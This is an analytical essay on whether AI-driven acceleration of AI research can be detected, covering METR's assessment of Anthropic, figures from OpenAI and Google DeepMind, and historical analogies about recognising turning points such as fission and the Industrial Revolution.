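AI companies own most of the data that would help estimate how strong the feedback is. By the end of November 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all said something about how much AI was speeding up their research, and Anthropic had let outsiders study its internal records. These figures are the best evidence so far on whether an intelligence explosion is starting. But a group of experts had warned before most of the figures existed that such data might not settle the question.

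### Four futures that begin alike

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), part of Georgetown University, held a closed workshop for people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. They broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion was possible and worth preparing for, but not on how likely it was. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, the workshop's report, found that participants often talked past each other because they pictured automation in different ways. They describe four possibilities:

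- In an explosion, AI takes over a growing share of the research, and each gain helps it to take over more. It might raise productivity by 20% at first, then tenfold, a hundredfold and a thousandfold, overcoming each bottleneck soon after it appears.
- In a fizzle, AI also takes over more and more of the research, but the discoveries don't come fast enough to keep the acceleration going, and AI's abilities level off fairly early.
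- Under Amdahl's law, a rule in computer science about speeding up only part of a system, AI automates some work, such as writing code, but not other work, such as devising new research programmes. The work that people still do then sets the pace.
- With an expanding pie, people keep finding that further progress requires new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. Research may go very fast, but people remain central to it.

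Toner and colleagues adapted their diagrams of Amdahl's law and the expanding pie from Kapoor. Both diagrams fit Kapoor and Narayanan's view that people will continue to limit the pace.

A company that finds its research going twice as fast as before cannot tell from that alone whether an explosion has begun. In an explosion, the doubling would be an early step on the way to ten times. Under Amdahl's law, it could be the limit, because if AI makes half of the work instantaneous and can't do any of the rest, research will go only twice as fast. In a fizzle, the pace might double and then fall back. With an expanding pie, it might keep rising while the company went on hiring.

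More data might not help much, because people who expect slow progress and people who expect fast progress can both explain away results that surprise them. In 2025, AI models were bad at using a mouse and keyboard. Those expecting slow progress could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while those expecting fast progress could blame the software that connected the models to the computer. They could also disagree about the growing share of tasks that AI can do. It might speed up the automation of everything else, or it might only mean that AI is finishing the tasks that are unusually easy to describe and check, and will reach the hard ones sooner. Both views are reasonable, because a bottleneck that nobody has seen may not exist or may not have started to matter yet.

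Toner and colleagues also rank research work by difficulty, from engineering and running experiments up to having ideas and setting strategy. They knew of no benchmarks for ideas or strategy, so evidence that AI could do this work might not appear until shortly before it could do everything. They suggest timing how quickly AI climbs from one level to the next. This is sensible, but it assumes the later steps resemble the earlier ones. They warn that an enormous acceleration could happen in secret inside AI companies, with few visible effects until the resulting systems began to act outside them.

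### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR investigated this possibility at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. It wanted to know whether Anthropic's AI was improving faster than before and, if so, how much of the acceleration was due to AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews with employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power used for training, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

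Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The conclusion covers only "well-specified" tasks, which have clear instructions and results that a computer program or a language model can grade. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the score that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny and Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, give the same figures from METR's analysis:

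| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, using unpublished evidence too | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team |

The 95% interval understates the uncertainty in the result. Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. METR also had to assume a distribution for the difficulty of the benchmark tasks, and changing that assumption gives estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. Anthropic would have made about thirteen months' worth of progress in the past year at 1.1, which hardly anyone would notice, and nearly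 three years' worth at 2.9.

METR offered two possible explanations for why the estimate fell to 1.4 when it included other developers' models. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case comparing it with them could hide some of its progress.

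Including unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with the model called Mythos, and had otherwise continued at its old rate. A single jump would not suggest that AI was speeding up research, because progress would be no faster afterwards. The newer internal models make that argument hard to maintain. METR placed each unreleased model on the timeline by the date when most employees could use it. Outsiders had neither the dates nor the scores. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos and did not plan to release it, so anyone who followed only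 public releases would not have seen it in the trend.

The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. METR judged that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. The company's staff disagreed about AI's share. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking that AI was the main cause. Readers therefore have to take the assessment's most important judgement largely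 on trust.

The restriction to well-specified tasks also matters a lot. Epoch AI found that progress on several public measures of AI sped up around the time of the first reasoning models in 2024, but warned that it might have sped up less on tasks whose results are harder to check. METR's comparison period includes that earlier acceleration, so the pace that has since doubled may already have been fast. But Brinsa notes that Anthropic itself had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which would exaggerate the later rise.

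The tests are also becoming less useful, because Anthropic's models now get close to full marks on many benchmarks, which then can't measure further improvement. Two weeks after the assessment, METR published its own tests of public models on skills that matter for AI research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that those skills were also getting harder to measure. If so, an intelligence explosion might become harder to detect as it got closer, at least for anyone relying on benchmarks.

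METR understood that AI could not yet, entirely on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model. Researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life" that suggested this could come soon. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is more informative than an outsider's finding would be, because METR saw internal forecasts and could question the people doing the work. But researchers may still not notice a bottleneck until they run into it, as Toner and colleagues warn.

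### A threshold that nobody can date

Anthropic had already written down what would count as a dramatic acceleration. As Cotra summarises the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company reaches its threshold when two conditions hold:

1. It observes or expects AI capabilities as a whole to improve twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
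2. The automation of AI research is a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

In April Anthropic had clarified its earlier wording, about compressing two years of progress into one, after readers found it ambiguous. According to the explanation quoted on the site AI for Less Suffering, people could have taken the wording to mean doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic meant doubling the rate of progress, which is much harder to achieve, because researchers can become much more productive without progress speeding up by the same amount.

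Anthropic first tried to judge its position against the threshold partly by surveying its staff. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the risk report that Anthropic had published in February and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size and the framing and coarseness of its questions. Earlier METR research had also shown that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately.

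In its August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that a misaligned model would act harmfully in a high-stakes situation from "very low" to "low", according to Axios. The company also said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though the pace had not yet doubled. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic was less confident of this than before, because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements.

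METR also read a private version of the August report, which was less definite. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just below two and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But the private version also said "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. A reader who learns only that the pace has not yet doubled might imagine a factor of 1.3 or 1.5, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

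METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed its threshold by then. The Associated Press story *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

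In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing required before it could sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. A company has legal reasons to disclose risks in such a filing and commercial reasons not to exaggerate them. Cotra read METR's assessment and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

METR thought the company might have crossed its threshold by July, Anthropic still placed the crossing in the near future in November, and Cotra placed it in the past. None of them is obviously wrong, because the estimates run from 1.1 to 2.9 and the threshold is a factor of two for capabilities as a whole, while the measurements cover tasks that are easy to grade. Having this threshold is still much better than having none, because people at least know which number they are arguing about. But if a company had promised to stop training on the day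 it reached two, nobody could have identified that day.

The size of the speedup also depends on what progress is compared with. Suppose METR's central guesses are right, so that progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. If the old rate was 1, the new rate is 2 and the rate without AI would be 1.2, which makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI (2 ÷ 1.2). Benzinga described Anthropic's August claim as a comparison with research done without AI, whereas the threshold compares progress with the past. Anthropic could therefore have reached a factor of two on one comparison but not the other.

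### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

A doubling may sound modest for a company whose AI writes most of its code. Cotra argues that it implies something far more dramatic about the researchers, in three steps:

1. AI capabilities depend on algorithms and on computing power used for training. If computing power grows no faster than before, better algorithms have to supply all the extra progress. Cotra estimates that algorithms would need to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall rate. Allowing for doubt about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it, she uses a range of 2 to 3.
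2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments, and AI supplies only the labour. Cotra assumes that they are about equally important, in a standard economic formula where progress is proportional to the square root of each. Making progress 2 to 3 times as fast through labour alone then takes the square of that, or 4 to 9 times as much labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner. AI's contribution therefore has to keep growing just to hold progress at its new pace, and after several months Cotra thinks it may have reached about ten times.

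If algorithms used to provide half of all progress, they have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2), or 2.5 times as fast if they used to provide two-thirds. Counting only the 80% of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI lowers these figures to 2.6 and 2.2, which are still within Cotra's range.

The second step is more sensitive to its assumptions. If labour counts for only a third, as Ho and Whitfill's estimate of research spending suggests, the square becomes a cube, and the answer is 8 to 27 times as much labour. If labour counts for two-thirds, the answer is about 3 to 5 times as much. Disagreement about how much experiments matter can therefore change the result more than all the uncertainty in METR's benchmark figures does.

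To illustrate the third step, suppose a year of progress at the old pace doubles the labour each new discovery takes, and the company keeps up by doubling its staff every year. If progress becomes twice as fast, each discovery takes four times as much labour after a year, but the staff has only doubled. AI has to provide another factor of two, in addition to whatever made progress faster.

Cotra compares a tenfold increase to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside. She stresses that this is different from giving each researcher nine colleagues, because a team of ten does not get ten times as much done per hour as one person. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved such an increase by hiring any number of people. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, used a similar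 idea to discuss an earlier claim that AI had made Anthropic's staff four times as productive. It asked whether the company would be equally happy with no AI and employees who did everything, including meetings and thinking, at four times their normal speed. The author thought this very unlikely, but would have expected powerful AI much sooner if it were true.

Cotra found some support for her tenfold figure in informal Slack polls at Anthropic. Employees, voting with emoji, estimated on average that the best internal model made them about twelve times as fast at their own work in October. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In METR's (2026) survey of AI users, respondents typically said that AI made them three times as fast but raised the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2 times. If Anthropic's staff were also reporting speed, the twelvefold figure probably overstates their real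 gain, and its closeness to Cotra's figure may be a coincidence.

Other figures from Anthropic show how much a speed-up can shrink between a single task and the company's overall progress:

| What improved | By how much |
|---|---|
| Speed of training code after the AI has optimised it, April 2026 | About 52 times the original |
| Employees' own estimates of their speed, October 2026 | About 12 times |
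| Code merged per engineer per day, spring 2026 | 8 times |
| Growth in benchmark scores, year to October 2026 | 1.9 times |

The figure for training code comes from a test that Anthropic gives to each new model. Tom's Hardware notes that Claude Opus 4 achieved only a threefold improvement in May 2025. The gain since then is huge, but the task has an exact score, and AI is best at tasks of that sort. Anthropic warned that the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality.

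Thomas Kwa of METR nevertheless used the extra code to estimate how much more productive Anthropic's researchers had become. Kwa (2026) calculated that, if each line was as good as before and no wordier, standard economic models all implied that coding agents alone had made them more than twice as productive. He presented this as his own opinion, and some of his colleagues disagreed. His estimate is well below Cotra's, but it covers only coding agents and an earlier period, so both could be roughly right.

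If Cotra is even roughly right, METR's finding would count against the most severe kind of shortage of chips for experiments. On one plausible setting of the formula that Forethought used, such a shortage would stop software progress from ever more than doubling, no matter how much labour AI provided. Cotra's first step requires software progress to have more than doubled already. This argument fails if Anthropic also increased its computing power for experiments faster than before, and METR ruled out such an increase only for training.

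Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz quotes a slightly slower extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and is plausibly close to automating it fully by the end of that year. Both depend on the trend continuing, and the third step of Cotra's argument is a reason to doubt that it will. AI's contribution could grow from ten times to twenty while progress stayed at twice its old pace, because discoveries had become harder to make. Employees would feel that everything was speeding up even though the company was in a fizzle. To tell a fizzle from a continuing acceleration, someone would have to track how both AI's contribution and the pace of progress changed over at least another year.

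### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has published more about what its AI can do than about how fast it is improving. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company said it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern". It still aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI set the goal and judged its own success, so the announcement is weaker evidence than a measurement would be.

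OpenAI provided measurements two months later, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). It estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, which suggests that the company finds it very useful, although OpenAI does not pay list prices for its own models.

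Doubling an agent's success rate on single tasks can much more than double its success rate on longer projects. Suppose a project consists of four such tasks in a row, and the agent must succeed at all of them without help. At 23% per task it would finish about one project in 360, and at 46% about one in 22. That is a sixteenfold improvement, but the agent still fails at more than 95% of projects. Someone could therefore use the same figures to argue either that an explosion is coming or that people will remain essential.

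The mix of tasks may also have changed. Researchers choose which tasks to give an agent, and they probably give it harder ones as they come to trust it. The success rate would then understate the agent's improvement, but it would overstate it if researchers had learned to avoid tasks the agent usually fails. OpenAI's results vary widely between kinds of work, which suggests that the work AI does badly could limit the overall speedup, as in Amdahl's law, but only if AI stays bad at that work.

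Google DeepMind looked at its own rate of progress and reached a different conclusion from METR's. It found no significant acceleration, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). The company's internal index of capabilities rose at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. A recent model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and investment in the organisation.

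This result shows that a company can automate most of its coding without much effect on its rate of progress, as Narayanan would expect. But it doesn't refute METR's finding about Anthropic. One company may use AI better than the other, or they may have had different starting points. Their indexes may also measure different things. On METR's lowest estimate, 1.1, Anthropic's progress would look almost as steady as Google DeepMind's.

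Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, soon gave a different impression. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026) reported an interview in which he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. Much may have changed in a few weeks, or the two statements may have used different definitions. In the broad sense that Karpathy and Musk use, AI that helps build its successor is already improving itself, whether or not progress is accelerating. Releasing models more often is also not the same as improving them faster, since a company can release the same amount of progress in smaller steps.

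Executives also have reasons to present AI as a cause of their company's success, especially when rivals are doing so. The October finding included figures for a specific index and a specific share of code changes, so it deserves more weight for the period it covers. But it doesn't cover what happened afterwards, and outsiders would need the November values of the same index to check whether Kavukcuoglu was right.

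### Who was in a position to know

METR's investigators probably knew more about acceleration at an AI company than any other outsiders. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice about what they could not share. Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public, and it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its conclusions depended on that material.

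METR also published a table of what it had seen but could not describe. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material included important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. An economist would most want these for estimating r. The public therefore learned that progress had probably doubled, but little that would help predict whether it would double again.

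Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. This is a serious reason, because a detailed account of how to speed up AI research could make an intelligence explosion more likely. Withholding the information also suits Anthropic commercially, since it has competitors and an upcoming share sale. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up the company's research, though "it's hard to say exactly how much".

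Governments could see the evidence without making it public. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would answer the company's objection about rivals, as long as members of Congress and their staff kept the material secret.

METR depended on Anthropic's cooperation. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and halfway through the evaluation it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR acknowledged that criticising the redactions might affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. None of this suggests that the conclusion is wrong, and METR's criticism of the August report suggests that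 it was willing to displease Anthropic. But when most of the evidence is secret, readers must rely largely on the evaluator's independence.

People with full access were also uncertain. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who follows the subject closely, had expected less acceleration, only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz was surprised that anyone was surprised, because people inside the companies had been saying for some time that progress was speeding up.

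The investigation was also slow compared with the progress it was measuring. METR's view that Anthropic might already have crossed its threshold by 15 July became public on 5 November, sixteen weeks later. At twice the old pace, AI would have advanced in that time as much as it used to in about seven months. If research were fully automated and r were 1.89, progress would need not much more than sixteen weeks to go from twice the old pace to ten times it.

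In autumn 2026, a small number of people at Anthropic and METR had good reason to believe that AI was speeding up AI research at one company. This is recognition in the sense of detection, but they detected an acceleration in which people still did essential work, not the onset of one that could sustain itself. To detect that onset, they would have needed to know whether progress would keep speeding up if Anthropic stopped hiring and adding chips, and it was still doing both. Benchmark scores also can't show that a period is decisive for the rest of history, however steeply they rise.

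Everyone else had to rely on what the people with this knowledge told them. In a September essay that called for slower development, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators, such as METR, in the leading companies. Altman said he supported giving evaluators the same kind of access as employees. If the companies did this, the same evaluators could compare figures from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as they came in, and might find out whether the companies' progress really differed or they were just measuring it in different ways.

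## How well people have recognised turning points while living through them

In the 1960s the philosopher Arthur Danto argued that no amount of information about the present can settle how much it will matter to later historians. In October 2026, for example, METR could measure how fast Anthropic's models were improving, but nobody could tell how much that month would matter to historians in 2126. If Danto was right, people could detect an intelligence explosion and still not know that it was a turning point.

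### Danto's perfect witness

Danto imagined an "Ideal Chronicler" who knows everything that happens as it happens, even in other people's minds, and writes it all down at once. In 1618 the chronicler would record that Protestant nobles threw officials out of a window in Prague. But he could not write that the Thirty Years War had begun, because that is true only if the war lasts thirty years. Danto used the term "narrative sentence" for a sentence that describes one event by referring to a later one. Historians use such sentences constantly, so even a perfect record of the present would lack much of what they want to say about it.

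The philosophy paper *What did Danto show?* accepts this and adds that people can also miss an event's importance because they lack a concept. In 1831 Charles Darwin spent hours searching rocks in a Welsh valley for fossils without noticing the marks a glacier had left on them. He later thought these marks were as plain as the signs of a burnt-down house. Darwin could have recognised them without knowing anything about the future, since the glacier was long gone, but he did not yet know to look for them. The paper concludes that Danto's argument has little practical importance, because everyone already knows that they must wait to explain what is still unsettled, and people usually find the concepts they lack by investigating the present.

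Danto's argument affects some claims about AI much more than others. "The intelligence explosion began in 2026" is a narrative sentence if it means that years' worth of progress followed within months. "AI research now speeds itself up enough to keep accelerating" describes the strength of the feedback today, so someone with good enough measurements could know it was true even if a war stopped all AI research the next day. The claim that the change will decide the rest of history is a narrative sentence with no end date, so nobody could ever be certain of it. People could still give it a probability, as a well-informed diplomat in 1618 could have thought a long war likely.

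### Two million diplomatic cables

Danto could be right in principle without it mattering much, if people can usually tell which events will turn out to be important. Risi, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting history*, tested this on 1,952,029 cables from the US State Department, written between 1973 and 1979. Decades later, the department's historians chose 1,723 of them, fewer than one in a thousand, for the official published record of American foreign policy. To estimate how important each cable had seemed when it was sent, the researchers used 22 labels that diplomats had attached, such as how secret it was and whether the president or secretary of state should see it. As a stand-in for the Ideal Chronicler, they also trained a machine learning model on the text and labels of cables from 1973–1978. These are the results for the cables of 1979:

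| | Diplomats' labels | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Cables picked out as historic | 770 | 200 |
| Correct picks | 17 | 27 |
| False alarms | 753 | 173 |
| Historic cables missed, out of 168 | 151 | 141 |

Both methods missed more than four-fifths of the historic cables, and most of their picks were wrong. But only about one cable in 1,900 was historic that year, so the diplomats did far better than chance by being right once in every 45 picks. The labels also worked well when the researchers mixed the historic cables with an equal number of others. People at the time had some idea of what was important, but not enough to find a few historic events among hundreds of thousands.

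The model wrongly gave one of the lowest scores among the historic cables to a message about a policy against hiring gay people, which scholars now see as part of the history of gay rights. Some of its 173 false alarms were not really mistakes, since 83 covered the same subjects as its correct picks and historians had little reason to print every cable about one negotiation.

Matthew Connelly, a historian on the team, told Scientific American that he thought there was "a kind of narcissism of the present". But the study may make the diplomats look worse than they were, because secrecy and urgency show what needed attention that day. A diplomat could mark a cable urgent without expecting anyone to read it fifty years later.

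The results also give a rare measurement of how informative such judgements are. The labels were about 43 times as likely to pick out a historic cable as an ordinary one, and the model about 300 times as likely. MacAskill guessed that impressive evidence of living at the hinge of history should raise the odds that we do by a factor of at most 100. The results are about cables rather than centuries, so they don't confirm his figure, but they do show that well-informed judgements can still usually be wrong when what they are meant to identify is rare enough. Judging whether AI is a turning point is easier in one way, because it involves a single prominent candidate.

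### Nuclear fission

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". He had good reason to think so, because physicists transformed atoms by firing particles at them, nearly all the particles missed, and the experiments used far more energy than they released.

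The physicist Leo Szilard was in London when he read about the speech. Soon afterwards, while waiting to cross a street, he thought of a way round the problem. If an atom that absorbed one neutron released two, those could set off two more atoms, and the reaction would spread by itself. He patented the idea and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

Szilard did not know which element would work, and he spent years on the wrong ones. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty suggesting that it withdraw the patent. That week in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann were writing up the experiments that revealed uranium fission. Szilard heard about them in January and told the Admiralty to ignore his letter. He would have counted as a doubter in a survey of physicists that December, even though he had foreseen more than the others.

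Enrico Fermi split uranium in Rome in 1934 without realising it. He thought he had made new, heavier elements, and when the chemist Ida Noddack suggested that the nuclei might be breaking apart, hardly anyone took her seriously. Like Darwin, Fermi had the evidence in front of him and explained it with the ideas he already had. In early 1939, by Szilard's account, Fermi answered "Nuts!" to the suggestion that uranium might sustain a chain reaction, and explained that the possibility was remote, perhaps 10%. The physicist Isidor Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if it means that we may die of it.

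Fermi produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction less than four years later. His estimate of 10% may still have been reasonable, since unlikely things sometimes happen, but Rabi was right that a 10% chance was far too high to dismiss.

Fermi was much better at recognising the threshold for a self-sustaining reaction once he could measure how close it was. As his team in Chicago stacked layers of graphite and uranium in 1942, he counted neutrons after each addition and worked out in advance which layer would reach it. He could do this because the reaction strengthened in a regular way as the pile grew. An AI company might forecast the onset of an intelligence explosion similarly, but it would need a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research that is nearly as good as Fermi's neutron counts. No company has published such a measure.

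Very few people knew about the work on the atomic bomb. Newspapers had reported fission in 1939, but American physicists began to withhold their results the next year, and Harry Truman learned the details of the bomb only after he became president in April 1945. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing research on fission, inferred that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge that the Soviet Union build one too. Researchers outside the AI companies can look for similar gaps in what the companies publish, though a company may also stop publishing to protect its profits.

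### The Industrial Revolution

The Industrial Revolution happened in the open, yet the best economists of the time didn't foresee its effects. Adam Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, the year James Watt's improved steam engine went into commercial use. Smith had known Watt in Glasgow, and he explained how dividing up work made a pin factory more productive. But he thought a country's soil, climate and situation limited how rich it could become, and that wages and profits would be low once it reached the limit.

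Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population tends to outgrow the food supply, which keeps pulling wages back towards subsistence. In 1817 David Ricardo also expected growth to stall. He thought that as the population grew, farmers would have to use worse land, rents would rise and profits would fall until investment stopped, and that better machinery could delay this but not prevent it. But by 1901 England and Wales had more than three times as many people as in 1801, and they were much richer on average.

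These mistakes were understandable. For most of history, better harvests had mainly increased the population rather than making people richer. The change was also too slow to see. Economic historians now estimate that British output per person grew by well under 0.5% a year in the late eighteenth century. At 0.3% a year, it would have risen by 13% in forty years. A war or a few bad harvests could easily hide a rise that small, and nobody was compiling national accounts. Most English speakers learned to call these events the Industrial Revolution only from Arnold Toynbee's lectures, published in 1884.

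Malthus and Ricardo relied on diminishing returns, as Thorstad does when he argues that ideas get harder to find. They were right that extra work on the same land produces less and less, but they underestimated how quickly coal and new inventions would make up for it. Their mistake doesn't refute Thorstad, because diminishing returns have outweighed such gains in many other cases, but it shows that a theory can fit centuries of evidence and then fail during the change that people most need to predict.

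Some people did expect great things of steam. In a poem of 1791, Erasmus Darwin, Charles's grandfather, predicted that it would soon drive barges, fast carriages and flying chariots. This is weak evidence that he saw what the economists missed, because readers remember the lines for the barges and carriages, which arrived, and tend to overlook the failed prediction about flying chariots.

### People who were sure and wrong

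People have expected turning points that never came at least as often as they have missed real ones. William Miller, a farmer in New York State, calculated from the Book of Daniel that Christ would return in about 1843. He read a prophecy of 2,300 days as 2,300 years and counted from 457 BC. When Christ did not appear, his followers corrected for the lack of a year zero and settled on 22 October 1844. Tens of thousands of people waited for that day. They had calculated correctly from the false premise that the Book of Daniel gave a date for Christ's return.

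People have made the same kind of mistake without religion. French revolutionaries restarted the calendar at Year I in 1792, and Napoleon abandoned the new one after little more than thirteen years. The revolutionaries were right that they were living through a turning point, but they badly misjudged what would follow. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do.

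Belief in an intelligence explosion resembles Miller's movement in some uncomfortable ways. Believers expect everything to change soon, for much better or much worse, and think most people have failed to notice. A story like that attracts followers whether or not it is true, so its popularity is weak evidence of its truth. But the resemblance can't show that the belief is false, because the physicists who feared an atomic bomb in 1939 would have sounded much the same.

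How believers treat evidence is more informative. Miller's followers changed their date only after it had passed, whereas AI forecasters often change theirs in advance, sometimes to later dates. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered the estimated probability that AI would fully automate AI research before 2028, because progress that year had not been unusually fast. The AI Futures Project has also checked its own predictions. Its scenario *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), described AI taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent during 2027, which was their single most likely year, though their median dates were later. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the pace described in the scenario. They later raised this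 estimate to about 75%.

Miller's followers also could not bring about the Second Coming, whereas many people who expect an intelligence explosion work for companies that are trying to automate AI research. Their belief makes the event more likely but also raises the value of their shares, which is a reason to check their claims more carefully.

### What examples chosen with hindsight can support

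To find out how often people recognise turning points, a historian would have to count the ones they recognised, the ones they missed, the ordinary times they mistook for turning points and the ordinary times they correctly ignored. Fission and the Industrial Revolution can only belong to the first two groups, because everyone knows they mattered. Miller belongs to the third. The fourth group is probably by far the largest, but almost nobody writes about it. Many physicists must have correctly dismissed schemes for new sources of power, for example, but are not remembered for doing so.

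Yudkowsky used Fermi's story to argue that a leading expert can be badly wrong about a breakthrough only a few years away, and one clear example is enough to show that this is possible. It doesn't show that experts are usually wrong, or that their doubts are a sign of an approaching breakthrough. The cable study is the only one of these sources that counts all four groups, but most of its events were much smaller than a revolution.

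### What forecasters expected of 2026

Forecasts about AI are better evidence because people wrote them down before they knew the answer. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared his own and other people's predictions with what had happened by October. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI most, and AI experts did a little better. One of the forecasts comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey that began in April 2026.

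| What people forecast | What they expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics (over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics (Todd, August 2025) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of tasks AI completes 80% of the time (experts, superforecasters and the public, spring 2026) | 3 to 3.5 hours by the end of 2026 | About 3 hours by April 2026 |

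The last row is the most striking, because AI had more or less reached the level people expected for December before many of them answered. Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving a famous mathematical problem by the end of 2027. He thinks he went wrong partly because he expected the faster progress since 2024 to slow towards the older trend.

Most forecasters were right that AI would have little effect on total output and employment by now. Todd also found that the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic, since what they predicted within six months tended to take six to eighteen months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives prominent people a much worse record. It marks four of five settled predictions as misses, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But the site deliberately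 collects the most attention-grabbing predictions, and bold claims with early deadlines are the most likely to fail. Whether forecasters seem too cautious or too excitable therefore depends a lot on which forecasts are checked.

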